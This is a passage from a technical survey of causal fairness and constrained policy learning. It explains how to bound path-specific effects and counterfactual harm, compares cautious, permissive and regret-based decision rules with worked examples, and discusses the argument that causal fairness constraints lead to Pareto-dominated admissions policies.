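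Continuous variables raise a further problem because they have infinitely many response types. In *Stochastic Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects*, Padh, Zeitler and colleagues (2022) note that the bounds exclude nothing unless one restricts how variables can respond. They propose asking experts for these restrictions, such as a limit on how many times a drug's dose-response curve can change from bending upwards to bending downwards. One of their graphs includes a mediator that shares hidden causes with the outcome, but they bound the treatment's total effect rather than its effect along one path.

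### Selection into the dataset

Many of the fairness studies described so far treat the protected attribute as though it were randomly assigned, an assumption called ignorability. This is roughly plausible for sex at birth. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that it usually becomes implausible when a dataset covers only a selected group.

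In a dataset of law-school applicants, ignorability implies that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would look like those of the women who applied. But some of these men might never have applied, or even gone to college, if they had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the time they can study. Someone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but a model that assumes ignorability would predict that, without the disability, they would have been an average applicant.

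They also prove that ignorability fails after selection in one widely used dataset. The Adult dataset contains American census records from 1994, and *Fair Inference On Outcomes* used it to constrain the effects of sex on income. Women make up 33 percent of the dataset but about 51 percent of the population, so a woman's chance of appearing in it is 47.5 percent of a man's. If ignorability held after selection, a woman with any given characteristics would be 47.5 percent as likely to appear as she would have been if born male, so no woman's chance could exceed 47.5 percent. But the compilers kept everyone in the census database who met certain conditions, such as working a positive number of hours and earning more than 100 dollars, so a woman who met them was certain to be included.

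The proof assumes that ignorability holds in the whole population. If it does not, the earlier studies' assumption already fails. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their proof because ignorability is doubtful there, since a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. For law-school and credit data, they have no fixed inclusion rule from which to prove a violation, so their objection rests on reasoning about who applies.

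The path-specific estimates from the Adult data are therefore not guaranteed to measure the intended effects, although the proof doesn't show how far off they are. A designer could drop the ignorability assumption and let the protected attribute share hidden causes with every other variable. The response-type method would still work then, but the bounds may be as wide as those Wu and colleagues found with a hidden common cause.

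### Choosing a policy when the limit lies inside the bounds

Suppose the service with three messages knows the value of each message from a trial, but because of hidden differences between users, it can only determine that the effect of message 1 through persuasion is between 1 and 3. Message 2 still adds nothing through persuasion, and the limit ε is 0.5. If the policy shows message 1 with probability p and message 2 otherwise, its value is 2.6 + 2.2p and its forbidden effect is between p and 3p.

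A cautious designer requires the upper bound to meet the limit, so 3p ≤ 0.5 and the policy shows message 1 with probability 1/6. A permissive designer objects only to a proven violation, so only the lower bound must meet the limit and p can be as high as 1/2.

One can also minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy one could choose knowing the true effect. This approach requires a penalty for exceeding the limit, such as 4 points per unit of excess.

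- If the true effect is 1, the best choice is p = 1/2, and a lower p loses 2.2 × (1/2 − p).
- If the true effect is 3, the best choice is p = 1/6. Raising p by one unit would add 3 units of excess, which cost 12 points, and 2.2 points of value, so a higher p loses 9.8 × (p − 1/6).

The two losses are equal at about p = 0.23, where the worst-case regret is 0.60.

The simplest option is to use the baseline whenever the bounds don't guarantee that the preferred action meets the constraint. Message 1 might exceed the limit, so everyone sees the baseline message.

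| Rule | Probability of message 1 | Value | Possible forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/6 | 2.97 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Least worst-case regret | 0.23 | 3.10 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Permissive | 1/2 | 3.70 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| Fall back on the baseline | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

The permissive rule gains 0.73 points over the cautious one, but its forbidden effect may be three times the limit. It also lets the designer benefit from worse data. If the range widened so that the lower bound fell from 1 to 0.5, the designer could show message 1 to everyone. Under the cautious rule, the designer benefits from better data. Reducing the upper bound from 3 to 2 lets the designer use message 1 a quarter of the time and raises the value to 3.15. For a designer who wants the limit to protect users, this is a strong reason to prefer the cautious rule.

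The regret rule can also violate the limit, by up to 0.18 in this example. As the penalty for a violation rises, its policy approaches the cautious one. The result also depends on what regret is measured against. If the designer measured it against the baseline message instead of the best informed policy, the worst case would always be an effect of 3, and a penalty of 4 points would lead to exactly the cautious policy. Falling back on the baseline loses value because it ignores message 2 and every mixture of messages.

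The cautious rule also extends to policies that depend on a person's characteristics. Replacing the forbidden effect δ(x) in the threshold rule with its upper bound δ⁺(x) gives a policy that acts when τ(x) > λδ⁺(x). This policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit if the bounds are correct, but it may be stricter than necessary because the worst cases for different groups may not all be possible in the same model.

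A limit of zero is much harder to certify. Message 2 and the baseline each persuade 20 percent of users, but not necessarily the same users. Suppose persuasion adds between 3 and 5 points, depending on the person. If the two messages persuade entirely different people, message 2 might add 5 points for each user it persuades and lose only 3 for each user the baseline would have persuaded. Its average effect through persuasion could then be as high as 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 0.4 points, or as low as −0.4 if the 3 and 5 are swapped.

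With ε = 0, the cautious designer can no longer use message 2, which leaves only the baseline and lowers the value from 2.6 to 1.8. A tolerance of 0.1 would allow message 2 a quarter of the time and raise the value to 2.0. When the data only bound the effect, a small positive tolerance may therefore be needed to do better than the baseline.

### Learning under a bounded constraint

Work on fairness has usually used the cautious rule. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply it to the effect of a protected attribute along all causal paths together, within each group of people with the same characteristics. Finding this effect for a woman with a given education, for example, requires knowing what her education would have been if she were a man. This can't be learned from the data, so Wu, Zhang and Wu bound the model's decision for her as a man using the education levels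 that give the highest and lowest chances of approval.

They then adjust an existing classifier by changing its decisions with certain probabilities. A linear program finds the probabilities that minimize errors while keeping both bounds within the tolerance for every group. They tested this with a tolerance of 0.05 on synthetic data, for which they could compute the true effects. The adjusted classifier's effects were at most 0.049, while the original's reached 1.

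On the Adult data, the adjustment reduced one classifier's accuracy from 77.2 to 69.5 percent. A model restricted to characteristics that sex does not affect was 66.9 percent accurate, so the adjusted classifier, which also used the other characteristics, recovered only a quarter of the accuracy lost by excluding them. At a tolerance of zero, it would lose this advantage, because the highest and lowest chances of approval would have to be equal and decisions could no longer depend on anything that sex affects.

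*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) uses the same kind of bound while an algorithm is still learning which actions work. It bounds the reward a person would receive if their protected attribute were different.

These methods all require the causal graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the cautious rule to graphs where some arrows have unknown directions. Checking every possible graph would take too long, but the paper shows that the bounds depend only on which variables the protected attribute might affect. Its algorithm looks for these variables using the part of the graph around the attribute. It then requires the bounds for each possible set of affected variables to stay within the tolerance, here 0.05.

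| Dataset | Accuracy, unconstrained → cautious | Unfairness, unconstrained → cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.787 → 0.753 | 0.193 → 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.683 → 0.652 | 0.232 → 0.048 |
| Public health insurance | 0.784 → 0.748 | 0.247 → 0.037 |

The loss of accuracy is modest, but the unfairness scores depend on an assumed causal graph and so do not measure real-world unfairness. For each dataset, Su and colleagues randomly picked one of the graphs compatible with the learned structure and treated it as the true graph. The scores show that the method works if the true graph is one of those compatible graphs. The learning procedure also assumes no hidden common causes, so the selection problem in the Adult data affects these results as well as those of Wu, Zhang and Wu.

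Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, let the designer choose a maximum strength, Γ, for hidden common causes, because allowing any strength often gives useless bounds. A value of 1 means no hidden common causes, and larger values allow stronger ones. For example, suppose a protected group makes up half of the people with a given background. With Γ = 2, if everyone with that background belonged to the group, the probability of a given mediator value could be between 0.75 and 1.5 times the frequency observed in the group. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) also derives fairness bounds from an assumed limit, in this case on people's chances of receiving treatment.

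Schröder and colleagues train a neural network to make accurate predictions while keeping the worst-case effect within a limit:

minimize the prediction error subject to max(|upper bound|, |lower bound|) ≤ γ.

The method sets a separate limit γ on the direct effect, the indirect effect and the association due to common causes, and enforces these limits during training with Lagrange multipliers. Since the designer knows how the network's predictions depend on its inputs, only the attribute's effect on the mediators remains uncertain. A limit on the real outcome would be harder to enforce because hidden causes could also affect that outcome.

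The table gives the average bounds over five training runs on synthetic data with a hidden common cause.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect comes from having any constraint. Accounting for hidden causes appears to help more with the direct effect, but the simpler constraint's results had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so five runs are too few to be confident. Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. The unconstrained model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the constrained model predicted similar lengths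 for both.

The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, which cannot be checked from the data. A designer could raise Γ until the constrained model becomes too inaccurate to use, then ask experts whether hidden causes that strong are plausible. This at least reduces the assumption to a single number that people can debate.

### When the value is uncertain as well

In all these methods, the designer can estimate the objective but the constraint is uncertain. Without a randomized trial, hidden causes can also make a policy's value uncertain. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong in ways the records omit, the drug would seem better than it is.

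Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, address this problem by minimizing worst-case regret relative to current practice. A standard method weights each patient by the inverse of their estimated chance of receiving the treatment they got. To allow for hidden causes, they let these weights vary within a range and look for the policy whose largest regret over that range is smallest. If the candidates include current practice, which has zero regret, the chosen policy can't do worse than current practice for any weights in the range. The journal version, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, warns that policies learned without this allowance can do harm instead of good.

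This approach bounds only a policy's value and does not limit the effect along any path, so a policy that is certain to beat current practice might do so entirely through a forbidden mediator. A designer who also wants to limit the forbidden effect would have to add an upper bound on it as a separate constraint.

Bounds on the value can also come from the data alone. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, derive them from the propensity score, the chance that a person with given characteristics receives an action. Suppose that 90 percent of similar patients received a drug and that outcomes are between 0 and 1. The average outcome if all of them had received the drug is within 0.1 of the average among those who did. If only 10 percent received it, the two averages can differ by up to 0.9. Jung and Kang extend the bounds to policies that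 randomize, but not to effects along particular paths.

The value is therefore most uncertain for actions that people rarely took, so a designer who guards against the worst case will tend to stay close to current practice. This is safe only if current practice stays within the limit. If screeners at the child-abuse hotline made biased decisions in the past, measuring regret against those decisions would make correcting the bias look risky.

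## 2020 to 2026: constraints on harm to individuals along a path

The constraints so far limit an average, either over everyone or within groups of similar people, so gains for some can cancel losses for others. Suppose half of a service's users would score 3 without persuasion and half would score 5. A message persuades all of them, raising the first half to 5 and lowering the second half to 3. The average effect through persuasion is zero, so the message satisfies even a limit of ε = 0, although it changes every user's score by 2 points.

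Applying the limit within each half would expose the problem, but only if the service could tell the two halves apart. It can't do so from the scores, because half of the users score 3 and half score 5 with or without persuasion, just as they would if persuasion had no effect on anyone.

### What a trial leaves open

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same problem in an A/B test, where a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page. If half of the users shown each version click, the new version may affect nobody, or it may cause half of the users to click and stop the other half from clicking. The test shows the distribution of outcomes under each version, but not how the same person would respond to both, because each user sees only one.

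The fraction negatively affected, Pr(Y(1) < Y(0)), is the share of people whose outcome is worse under the action than under the alternative. It depends on the joint distribution of each person's two outcomes, so even a perfect randomized trial doesn't identify it.

A trial does set limits on the share of people harmed. Suppose that 60 percent of patients survive without a drug and 70 percent survive with it. The drug may save 10 percent and kill no one. It can kill at most 30 percent, since only 30 percent die when they take it, and it would then have to save 40 percent. In general, if the chance of a good outcome is m₀ without the action and m₁ with it, the share harmed lies between max(0, m₀ − m₁) and min(m₀, 1 − m₁).

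For harm along a path, one of the two outcomes is a nested counterfactual such as Y(1, M(0)), which is never observed for anyone. Identifying its distribution requires the earlier assumptions, including cross-world independence, and even then it remains unknown how the two outcomes are paired within individuals.

### Penalizing unfair decisions about individuals

The first response came from work on fairness. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of hiring for a physically demanding job. An applicant's gender may affect the decision directly or through either their number of children or their physical strength, and in this example only the path through strength is considered fair.

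Chikahara and colleagues compare the decision each applicant would get as a woman with the decision the applicant would get if gender changed to male along the unfair paths only. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the chance that these two decisions differ. If this probability is zero, the unfair paths change nobody's decision.

The probability that the two decisions differ depends on how they are paired, which is unknown, so Chikahara and colleagues penalize an upper bound instead. Let p₀ and p₁ be the overall hiring rates in the two cases. If the two decisions were independent, they would differ with probability p₁(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁)p₀. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the true probability is at most twice this number, whatever the pairing. They train a classifier to minimize its prediction error plus λ times the same number.

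Estimating p₀ and p₁ requires the usual assumptions for path-specific effects, including no recanting witness and no hidden common causes. If there are hidden common causes, the new method can use bounds on p₀ and p₁ where these are available. It doesn't need to assume that hidden influences enter the equations as additive terms. An earlier method by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam needs this assumption to reconstruct each person's counterfactual characteristics.

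The penalty is much stricter than a limit on the average effect, as the table shows for cases where the average effect is zero.

| Hiring rate in both cases | Possible share of unfair decisions | Upper bound that the method penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0 to 20% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bound is zero only if the classifier hires nobody or everybody. A classifier that ignores both gender and number of children makes no unfair decisions, but if it hires 10 percent of applicants, its bound is still 36 percent. The bound is this loose because it uses only the two hiring rates, although the designer also knows how the classifier uses each characteristic. By contrast, the bounds that Wu, Zhang and Wu compute for people with the same characteristics are zero for decisions that ignore everything gender affects.

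Chikahara and colleagues compared the accuracy of four logistic regression models on synthetic hiring data, German credit records and the Adult income data.

| Training | Synthetic | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.8 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Limit on the average unfair effect | 83.4 | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| Penalty on individual unfairness | 78.2 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Leave out gender and other features on unfair paths | 76.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

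The true probability of an unfair decision could be computed on the synthetic data. Limiting the average effect brought it close to zero but left many unfair decisions about individuals, while the penalty brought both the average effect and the probability of an unfair decision close to zero.

In the Adult data, about 75.2 percent of the complete records show an income of 50,000 dollars or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be as accurate as the penalized model. A neural network trained with the penalty also scored 75.2 percent. These models may have become fair by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, which the penalty encourages.

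### Direct, indirect and total harm

A decision that differs isn't necessarily worse, and a designer may object only to losses. *Path-specific harm decomposition* therefore divides the fraction negatively affected by path:

Direct harm = Pr(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))

Indirect harm = Pr(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)))

Total harm = Pr(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0)))

For a new drug with toxicity as the mediator, direct harm is the share of patients whom the drug would make worse off even if toxicity stayed at its level under standard care. Indirect harm is the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off, given that they take the drug.

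Unlike average effects, these shares don't add up. The paper gives an example with two groups of equal size.

| | Y(0, M(0)) | Y(1, M(0)) | Y(1, M(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct path harms group 1, and the mediator then offsets the loss. In group 2, the mediator cancels a direct gain. Direct and indirect harm are each one half, but total harm is zero because no one's final outcome changes.

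When the outcome can take many values, the paper uses Makarov bounds, which give the range of each share that is compatible with the two outcome distributions. For indirect harm, let F₁(t) be the share of people who would score t or less if the mediator responded to the action, and F₀(t) the share if the mediator stayed at baseline. The action is taken in both cases. Then

lower bound = the largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t), or 0 if this is never positive

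upper bound = 1 − the largest value of F₀(t) − F₁(t), or 1 if this is never positive.

Suppose 40 percent of people score 10 or less when the mediator responds, compared with 25 percent when it doesn't. The response must then lower at least 15 percent of people from above 10 to 10 or below. If the two figures were swapped, the response would have to raise at least 15 percent from 10 or below to above 10, so it could harm at most 85 percent.

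Computing the bounds within groups of similar people and then averaging them makes them tighter. For example, suppose that the rate of good outcomes in a population is 50 percent whether or not the mediator responds. Indirect harm could then affect anywhere from 0 to 50 percent of people. The range narrows if the population is divided into two equal groups and the rates in each are known. If the rate is 10 percent in one group and 90 percent in the other, with or without the response, indirect harm affects at most 10 percent of people. If the response instead lowers the rate from 90 to 10 percent in one group and raises it from 10 to 90 percent in the other, indirect harm affects between 40 and 50 percent. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on the characteristics that define the groups.

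### How informative the bounds are

*Path-specific harm decomposition* tests its estimator on 300 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each. The table shows one version of the simulation, with shares in percent.

| | Average effect | True share harmed | Tightest possible bounds | Average estimated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.154 | 41.0 | 22.0 to 45.0 | 15.6 to 46.3 |
| Indirect | 0.067 | 22.3 | 17.7 to 79.7 | 12.8 to 85.0 |
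| Total | 1.220 | 22.0 | 8.2 to 33.3 | 6.9 to 36.1 |

The direct path harms 41 percent of people although its average effect is clearly positive, so a limit on the average effect would not detect this harm. The estimator corrects for errors in its fitted models, and its bounds are narrower than those of a simple estimator without this correction. But the bounds on indirect harm span more than 60 percentage points even when the distributions are known exactly.

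Bounds this wide are expected when a path has little effect on average. Suppose 100 people score 1 to 100, and the set of scores is the same with and without the path. The path may affect nobody, or it may harm 99 people by lowering their scores one point each while raising the lowest scorer to the top. With a continuous outcome, the upper bound is therefore 100 percent even for a path that does nothing. Counting only larger losses lowers the bound somewhat. In this example, at most 90 people could lose 10 points or more, and at most 50 could lose 50 or more.

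The paper also applies the method to adults in Moving to Opportunity, the housing-voucher experiment. The mediator is neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome is a measure of mental health. The estimated bounds on the share of participants harmed are 31.9 to 45.9 percent for direct harm, 4.2 to 93.5 percent for indirect harm and 33.7 to 48.2 percent for total harm. After allowing for sampling error, the paper concludes that the voucher harmed at least 27 percent of participants through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, even though it improved mental health on average.

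This figure depends heavily on the method, since the simple estimator gives a lower bound of 12.2 percent instead of 31.9. It also relies on the assumption that the voucher affects no common cause of neighbourhood poverty and mental health. Rudolph and Díaz, studying boys in the same experiment, treated moving home as such a cause, called a recanting witness. If moving affects adults' mental health other than through neighbourhood poverty, perhaps by separating them from friends, the direct and indirect bounds are unreliable. The total bounds don't need this assumption, because the experiment assigned vouchers at random.

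### Policies that limit total harm

Work on choosing policies has mostly dealt with total harm. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the medical principle of "do no harm", under which killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. If saving a patient is worth 1 and killing one costs k, the expected gain from treating people with characteristics x is

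τ(x) − (k − 1) · h(x) − c,

where τ(x) is the average effect on survival, h(x) is the share whom the treatment kills, and c is its cost. When k is 1, h(x) drops out and only the average effect matters. Otherwise the gain is unidentified, and Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy whose largest possible loss relative to some comparison policy is smallest.

The choice of comparison greatly affects the decisions. For the patients whose survival rises from 60 to 70 percent, τ is 0.1 and h is between 0 and 0.3. With no treatment costs, the decisions are as follows.

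| Cost of killing a patient, k | Worst-case gain from treating | Compared with never treating | Compared with the best informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.04 | Treat | Treat |
| 1.5 | −0.05 | Don't treat | Treat |
| 2 | −0.20 | Don't treat | Don't treat |

At k = 1.5, treating could lose 0.05 if the drug kills the largest possible number of people, but withholding treatment could lose 0.1 if the drug kills no one. A designer who measures loss against the best informed policy therefore treats. A designer who measures loss against treating everyone treats at all three values of k.

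Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a diagnostic catheter inserted into the artery between the heart and lungs. They estimate that the procedure raises the risk of death within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average, though it may help some patients. They varied k between 0.5 and 2 and computed the worst case for each policy. Using the catheter on almost everyone could harm up to 30 percent of patients, and using it on almost no one could fail to help up to 25 percent. The policy for k = 1 could harm up to 6 percent and fail to help more than 18 percent. Doctors chose who got the catheter, so all these figures assume that the records contain every common cause of that choice and survival.

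A designer can also cap harm directly by using the earlier threshold rule with h(x) in place of the forbidden effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a version that minimizes the share of people denied a useful treatment, subject to a cap on harm and a budget. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) estimate a policy's utility and an upper bound on the fraction of people it harms, then look for the highest-utility policy that meets the criterion. They prove that the learned policy's reward approaches the best achievable as the data grow.

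Several other methods build on this idea. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* starts from an existing policy and caps the worst-case harm from changing it. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to rank groups of people by a priority score and move each group straight to its best treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from each recorded outcome before running a standard learning algorithm. The penalty accounts for the size of losses as well as their frequency, so a trivial loss can count less than a serious one.

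*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) is about learning policies meant to keep the chance of harming the next person below a chosen level α, for yes-or-no outcomes. According to the paper, treating people at random with probability α would already achieve this, since a policy can't harm people it doesn't treat. The difficulty is finding a policy that also does some good.

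### Extending the cap to one path

None of these policy-learning methods limits harm along a particular path. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave utilities that depend on mediators to future work. *Path-specific harm decomposition* proposes maximizing expected benefit subject to a bound on indirect harm, but does not solve this optimization problem or test a policy. The closest completed work is Chikahara and colleagues' classifier, where the cause is a protected attribute instead of the decision.

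For a single yes-or-no decision, the missing step is short because the cautious threshold rule still applies. If h⁺(x) is the upper bound on indirect harm among people with characteristics x, the best policy acts when τ(x) > λh⁺(x). The pairing of outcomes in one group does not restrict the pairing in another, so the worst cases can occur in all groups at once. The cap is therefore no stricter than necessary to guarantee the limit.

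The harder problem is that h⁺(x) may be close to 1 for almost everyone, in which case the constraint mainly limits how many people the policy treats. In the housing experiment, the estimated upper bound on indirect harm was 93.5 percent. If this bound were the same for every kind of family, a designer who wanted to keep indirect harm below 5 percent could offer vouchers to only 5.3 percent of families, even if neighbourhood poverty had no effect on anyone's mental health.

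Narrower bounds require assumptions about how a person's outcomes under different decisions are related. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest assuming that these outcomes are close to independent. In the drug example, under exact independence the drug would kill 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent of patients, instead of anything from 0 to 30 percent. But a patient robust enough to survive without the drug is probably also more likely to survive with it, so the share could well be lower.

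### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Researchers disagree about whether a decision should depend on the pairing of outcomes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that it should, because any definition of harm that ignores what would otherwise have happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. The paper compares ways of choosing drug doses using a model fitted to trial data. Choosing by treatment effects led to needlessly harmful doses, while the paper's counterfactual method found doses that were much less harmful and just as effective. But trial data don't determine how outcomes pair up, so this result must depend partly on the model's assumptions.

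On the rival, interventional view, a treatment harms a group if it lowers the group's average outcome or utility. *Path-specific harm decomposition* cites a 2025 article by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud as an overview of this approach. The approach is appealing because decisions then depend only on quantities that an experiment could measure. A patient who knows nothing more about their own case has a 70 percent chance of surviving with the drug and a 60 percent chance without it, no matter how individual patients' outcomes with and without the drug are paired. A doctor who sets k at 2 and measures harm relative to no treatment withholds the drug to avoid a harm that no trial could confirm, and ten more patients in every hundred die as a result.

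The verdict also depends on which option counts as the default. Giving the drug harms between 0 and 30 percent of these patients relative to no treatment. If the drug is already standard care, withdrawing it harms between 10 and 40 percent. The principle of avoiding harm can therefore favour either option for the same patients.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* replies that the fraction negatively affected measures how many people an action makes worse off, which an average cannot show. It does not claim that this fraction is always the best measure. Averages over smaller groups have the same limitation, because two people with identical records can still respond in opposite ways. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die has a reason to care about the fraction even if they can only bound it.

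Ben-Michael and colleagues give a more practical answer. Their worst-case rules use the bounds, so they depend only on quantities that the data identify. For example, with k = 2 and no treatment as the comparison, patients who have a 60 percent chance of surviving without the drug receive it only if it raises that chance to at least 80 percent. A doctor can apply this rule without knowing how outcomes with and without the drug pair up in individual patients, but would still have to explain to patients why an improvement from 60 to 79 percent is not enough.

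Limits on harm along a path are harder to defend as protection for individuals. In the example with two groups, indirect harm is one half although nobody ends up worse off. If a message directly adds 5 points to each user's score and persuasion takes away 2, indirect harm is 100 percent although every user gains 3 points. Forbidding the message would protect no one from a worse outcome, so the designer needs another objection to the path, such as that a service should not change people's minds in this way whatever the result. That objection applies equally to users who gain from being persuaded, but a limit on harm ignores them. The measure used by Chikahara and colleagues fits the objection better because it counts changes in both directions.

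## 2022 onward: the objection that causal constraints make everyone worse off

A constraint can never raise the value of the best available policy, because it leaves the designer fewer policies to choose from. Designers usually accept any loss for the sake of fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that the constrained policy is usually a poor choice even for people who want more diversity, because another policy would give them both more diversity and better results.

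### A college with a limited number of places

The main example is college admissions. Race S affects an applicant's educational opportunities O. Opportunities affect both college preparation M and the admissions test score T, and preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the test score when it makes its decision A, and it can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Whether a student graduates depends on preparation and the admissions decision.

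The utility of admitting someone is

(chance of graduating if admitted) + β · [the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group].

The square bracket is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. The weight β is zero or more and depends on how much a stakeholder values diversity.

A committee might accept the effect of race through preparation but object to the path S → O → T → A, which may reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. Nilforoshan and colleagues define path-specific fairness for this path as

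E[A(S, T(O(s'), M(O(S)))) | W] = E[A | W] for every race s'.

On the left side of the equation, race changes to s' along the forbidden path only and keeps its real value S everywhere else. W is some part of what the college knows about applicants, and the equation must hold separately for each value of W. If W is everything the college sees, the equation must hold within each group of applicants who look identical to the college, whereas if W is constant, it only has to hold on average across the population.

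A real college could not check this constraint by experiment, because O is a recanting witness. Nilforoshan and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying every equation of their model.

### Why constrained policies are almost always dominated

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the budget has higher utility for every stakeholder. In the college example, stakeholders may disagree about diversity, but they all rank applicants of the same race by their chance of graduating. If the college admits one applicant and rejects a more promising one of the same race, every stakeholder would prefer to swap the two. An undominated policy must therefore have a single cut-off for each race.

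A path constraint often requires more cut-offs than that. Suppose a college has 1,200 places and 2,400 applicants. Two groups each have 600 applicants from rural schools and 600 from city schools. For group 1 applicants from rural schools, chances of graduating are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent. For the other three kinds of applicant, they are spread evenly between 40 and 100 percent. The college can observe each applicant's chance, and group membership does not affect which school someone attends. If the constraint forbids any effect of group membership within each kind of school, both groups must have the same admission rate within each kind.

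| Policy | Students from group 1 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Most graduates | 500 | 975 |
| Equal rates for the two groups overall | 600 | 970 |
| Equal rates at each kind of school | 600 | 965 |

The third policy needs a cut-off of 75 percent for group 0 and 55 percent for group 1 at rural schools, and 65 percent for both groups at city schools. The college therefore rejects a city applicant from group 1 with a 64 percent chance of graduating but admits a rural applicant from the same group with a 56 percent chance. The second policy avoids this and produces five more graduates with the same diversity, so every stakeholder prefers it to the third.

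The proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues generalizes this conflict. With two groups, an undominated policy has two cut-offs, and the budget determines one from the other, so the constraint at one value of W fixes both. Those cut-offs satisfy the constraint at a second value of W only by coincidence. In the example, equal rates at rural schools require the cut-offs to differ by 20 points, while equal rates at city schools require them to be the same. Both requirements can be met only if group 1 lags by exactly the same amount at both kinds of school.

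Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such coincidences almost never happen. If applicants can have only finitely many combinations of characteristics, the possible populations form a region of ordinary space, and the exceptions have zero volume in it, just as a line has zero area in a square. Continuous characteristics make the space infinite-dimensional, where no measure has all the useful properties of volume, so they use a concept called prevalence. They choose a few directions in which to alter a population slightly, then show that a random alteration in those directions has zero probability of producing an exception, whatever the starting population.

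For path constraints, the theorem requires W to take finitely many values and both groups to occur at two or more of them. The utilities must also have a continuous distribution, because if many applicants tie at the cut-off, the college can choose among them to satisfy extra constraints without losing utility.

"Almost always" describes how often a loss occurs, but the loss may be tiny. In the example, the loss is five graduates out of 970, and it would be smaller if group 1 lagged by nearly the same amount at both kinds of school.

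### When the constraint allows only a lottery

A second theorem covers the strictest version of the constraint, in which W is everything the college sees. It assumes finitely many kinds of applicant, all of which occur. Let Z be a characteristic that changing race along the forbidden paths would not alter. The theorem also assumes that if any applicant's race were different, they would have some chance of being any kind of applicant of that race with the same Z. Then, under any policy that satisfies the constraint, the probability of admission can depend only on Z. If there is no such characteristic, everyone must have the same probability of admission.

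Suppose the most favoured kind of applicant has an 80 percent chance of admission. The constraint requires this to equal the average chance of their counterfactual versions, who include every kind of applicant in the other group. No one's chance exceeds 80 percent, so the average can be 80 percent only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance. By the same reasoning, everyone in the first group must also have an 80 percent chance.

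Nilforoshan and colleagues give two cases in which the college does not have to admit by lottery. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may admit by age alone. If race changes everyone's score by exactly the same amount, the college can use cut-offs that differ by that amount. They consider such a uniform effect unlikely in practice.

The conclusion about a single lottery also depends on which paths are forbidden. The proof changes the applicant's race in the decision itself, which is correct if the direct path S → A is forbidden. If only S → O → T → A is forbidden, the paper's definition keeps race at its real value in the decision. The proof then shows only that the score cannot matter among applicants of the same race, so the college could run a separate lottery for each race. Either way, the policy is dominated, because filling each race's places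 with its highest scorers would produce more graduates.

The simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues has 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group. The college has places for half of the applicants, and β = 1/4. Members of the underrepresented group have fewer opportunities on average, and therefore less preparation and lower scores. For each of several causal definitions of fairness, including some that do not involve paths, Nilforoshan and colleagues found an alternative policy that admits more students from this group and produces more graduates. They report that the path constraint, with W as race and score, leads the college to admit everyone with probability one half.

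### Tolerances, averages and disagreement

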